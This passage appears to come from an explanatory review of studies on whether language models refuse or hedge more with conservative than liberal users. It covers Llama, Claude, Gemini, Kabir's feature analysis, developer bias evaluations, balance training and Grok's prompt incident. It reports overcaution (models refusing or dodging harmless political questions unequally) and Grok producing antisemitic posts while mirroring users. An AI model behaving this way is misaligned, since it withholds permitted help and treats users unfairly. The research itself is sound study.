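All three models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones, but their refusal rates for neutral users suggest that the reasons differ. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users about as often as conservatives, so the gap came mainly from refusing liberals less. Claude Haiku refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users, but the increase was much larger for conservatives.

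OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time, and its refusal rates for different users varied by no more than five percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rarely refused outright, but it often described the debate without giving the rating the question asked for. After retries, it gave no usable answer to 47% of prompts with a conservative user and 37% with a liberal one. This gap is the clearest evidence of hedging that differs by the user's political side, and counting only explicit refusals would have missed most of it.

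A ban on hateful content does not explain these gaps well. The questions came from national election surveys, and both Llama models refused conservatives more often on every topic, including climate change and healthcare. One possible reason is that the models tend to adapt their answers to the user. The conservative answer a model is about to give might then make it more cautious, even though the question is harmless. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test this explanation.

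The direction of the gap also varies between models from the same developer. When Timoneda held scripted conversations about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users more often than it answered other users. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of revealing the user's politics, so Claude Haiku's results don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's other models.

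Some differences in how often a model refuses requests are unlikely to be deliberate. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused users who said they were fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. The difference was 7% for right-leaning political requests and 10% for left-leaning ones. The model also treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who are among the most conservative in the league, much as it treated users who said they were conservative. Associations in the training text can therefore change how strictly a model applies a rule, even when the people who wrote the rule never considered those associations.

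### Refusal or missing ability

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) argues that a model that will not play a conservative may lack the knowledge to do so, although researchers often assume that safety training is stopping it.

Kabir put 126 two-option political questions on 12 topics to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered with no persona, as a liberal, and as a conservative. Kabir tested each of these conditions with no arguments in the prompt, with liberal arguments, and with conservative arguments. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues, while Gemma played both roles with few refusals. When Kabir used activation steering to push the models toward conservative answers, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often.

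To look for a cause inside the models, Kabir used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea. The 126 questions activated 18,458 features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. On average, a question activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Kabir then disabled Gemma's 71 most politically relevant features, and its refusals rose sharply on most topics. He concludes that Llama refuses because its political knowledge is limited, not because it has sophisticated safeguards.

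The experiment shows that disabling a model's political features can lead to refusals. But disabling any 71 useful features might do the same, so the result would be more convincing with a comparison test that disabled unrelated features. The feature counts also depend on the autoencoders, which other teams had trained on different text. Kabir tested the assistant version of Llama with an autoencoder built for the base model.

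Kabir found that both models activated more diverse features when playing conservatives, so a shortage of features does not explain why Llama refused that role in particular. Both models were less consistent in the role, which might reflect poorly organised knowledge but not a lack of it.

Other experiments on the same Llama model count against the explanation too. The model moved well toward the right-authoritarian corner when Bernardelle and colleagues' software prevented it from refusing, and Tam found that its base model could write in the voice of a conservative think tank. Both results suggest that Llama had learned enough to answer many of Kabir's two-option questions, though neither proves that it can play a conservative well.

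On Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, whereas Kabir found that Llama refused more often than Gemma on politics. The two models seem to refuse most readily on different subjects, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on different examples of what to refuse.

A model can fail to adopt a persona fully because it lacks the ability, even when it doesn't refuse to answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, longer persona descriptions moved the larger models further toward the ends of the economic axis but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, which still answered almost every question.

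### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Developers can test political behaviour before and after they change their training, but they publish only some of the results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five angles that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking whether they dismissed or amplified the user's view, expressed personal political opinions, gave one-sided coverage or refused without justification.

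GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Refusals were rare, and biased answers more often contained opinions, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias, but most of those users' questions have nothing to do with politics.

Charged liberal questions drew the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative askers moved answers much further. A left-of-centre starting point could produce both results. Suppose a model starts one unit left of neutral and any charged question moves it two units toward the asker. It ends three units left of neutral for the liberal but only one unit right for the conservative, even though it moved equally far both times.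 OpenAI's score is not a position on a left-right scale, so this is only a possible explanation.

The evaluation was designed to detect bias the user didn't ask for. It doesn't penalise a one-sided answer when the user requests it, so a low score doesn't show whether a model plays liberals and conservatives equally well.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request, such as for a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and separately counted refusals and mentions of opposing views.

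| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and almost none for Grok. Meta's stated concern about left-leaning models therefore did not guarantee that its model would treat both sides equally. The published scores do not show which side received the weaker answers.

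The comparison was not fully controlled, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness. A Claude model was also the main judge, although its judgements matched GPT-5's on 92% of the pairs checked.

Anthropic also published some of the character traits it has rewarded in training since early 2024. They include discussing politics without revealing a liberal or conservative identity, and not producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's views or serve as propaganda. If applied strictly, these traits would weaken partisan personas on both sides. Under Anthropic's current guidance, however, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when a user requests it, which works against that effect.

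One trait mentions a particular side by instructing the model to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. If this instruction favors either side, it should make conservative views easier to voice.

These traits did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from taking on assigned politics in a questionnaire. Its average displacement in Bućan and colleagues' experiment was 29.2 points, in the middle of the seven models. Training a model to keep its own views private may therefore affect its default answers more than the answers it gives in an assigned role, at least when it only has to choose an option.

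### Training for balance

Phan and colleagues measured models' behavior and also changed a model's training. They asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, and scored the answers for sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. The first measures whether the model framed both sides similarly, and the second measures how directly it did what the prompt asked.

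A model can score well on balanced framing or on helpfulness without treating both sides well. If it hedges every answer, its framing is balanced but its answers are unhelpful. If it adopts whatever slant the prompt invites, it is helpful but may still write more persuasively for one side. The researchers report that rewarding balance alone pushed the model toward hedging and refusal. Neutrality training can therefore weaken partisan personas as a side effect, even if it treats both sides alike.

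To solve this, they rewarded both qualities in one training run on Qwen3-14B, using roughly 500 prompts for each. For the balance prompts, they multiplied the score for even framing by a score for helpfulness, so a neutral answer with no useful content scored zero. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any commercial model they tested.

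About a thousand prompts were enough to change how a model treats opposing requests, but the scores don't show which side a model favoured. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency averages all the answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both. The study also left open whether the trained model became better at playing conservatives or liberals.

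### Grok's instructions and the US neutrality order

xAI, the developer of Grok, provides an unusually public example of deliberate adjustment because it has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. In July 2025 it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In its own account of the incident, xAI blamed other instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

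The Grok case shows that a developer can try to change a model's politics with a sentence in its prompt, and that the result may differ from what the developer wanted. If xAI's account is right, the worst answers came partly from Grok going along with users and not from a fixed political position. The published prompts show little about Grok's training, and they are not evidence that other developers write similar instructions.

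A developer's results can also change considerably between model versions. Of the commercial models that Phan and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average consistency (67.5%) and Grok 4.3 the lowest (48.4%). These figures cannot show whether the difference came from instructions, training or the models' different purposes.

The US government has also tried to influence these choices. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them, so a persona that the user requests is allowed. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies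 to write these standards into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation.

The order gives companies that sell to the government a reason to measure neutrality, but the work began before it. Anthropic had been rewarding its models for certain character traits since early 2024 and publishing political bias results since February 2025. OpenAI released its evaluation in October 2025, after months of work, and neither company's post mentions the order. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum.

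### Side effect or intent

The argument that developers intend the imbalance is based on how much control they have. They choose character traits, system prompts and examples of what to refuse, and Phan and colleagues' experiment suggests that they can correct uneven treatment without much data. A company that measures an imbalance and doesn't correct it has in some sense accepted it.

The political aims that developers have published suggest that they did not set out to make conservative personas worse, even if they accepted an imbalance. Meta described a left lean as a problem, Anthropic rewards respect for traditional values, and xAI encouraged politically incorrect claims. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies might not publish a partisan aim if they had one.

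The evidence for a side effect of safety rules is more specific. Refusals depend on which religion or nationality a request mentions, and even on which football team the user supports. Llama 2-Chat's conservative stances improved on defence and the size of government, but failed to improve mainly on issues where a rule against disparaging groups could apply. A partisan rule would probably have affected defence and the size of government too.

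Neither explanation accounts for the larger movement toward right-wing and authoritarian personas. If safety rules were the main influence, a hardline authoritarian persona should be among the hardest to adopt, yet Bućan and colleagues' models followed it more fully than the libertarian one. Refusals were also rare in their pilot, and the radical economic left persona retreated most clearly under extreme instructions. Safety training therefore explains refusals and weak arguments on particular issues better than it explains how far a model's questionnaire answers move.
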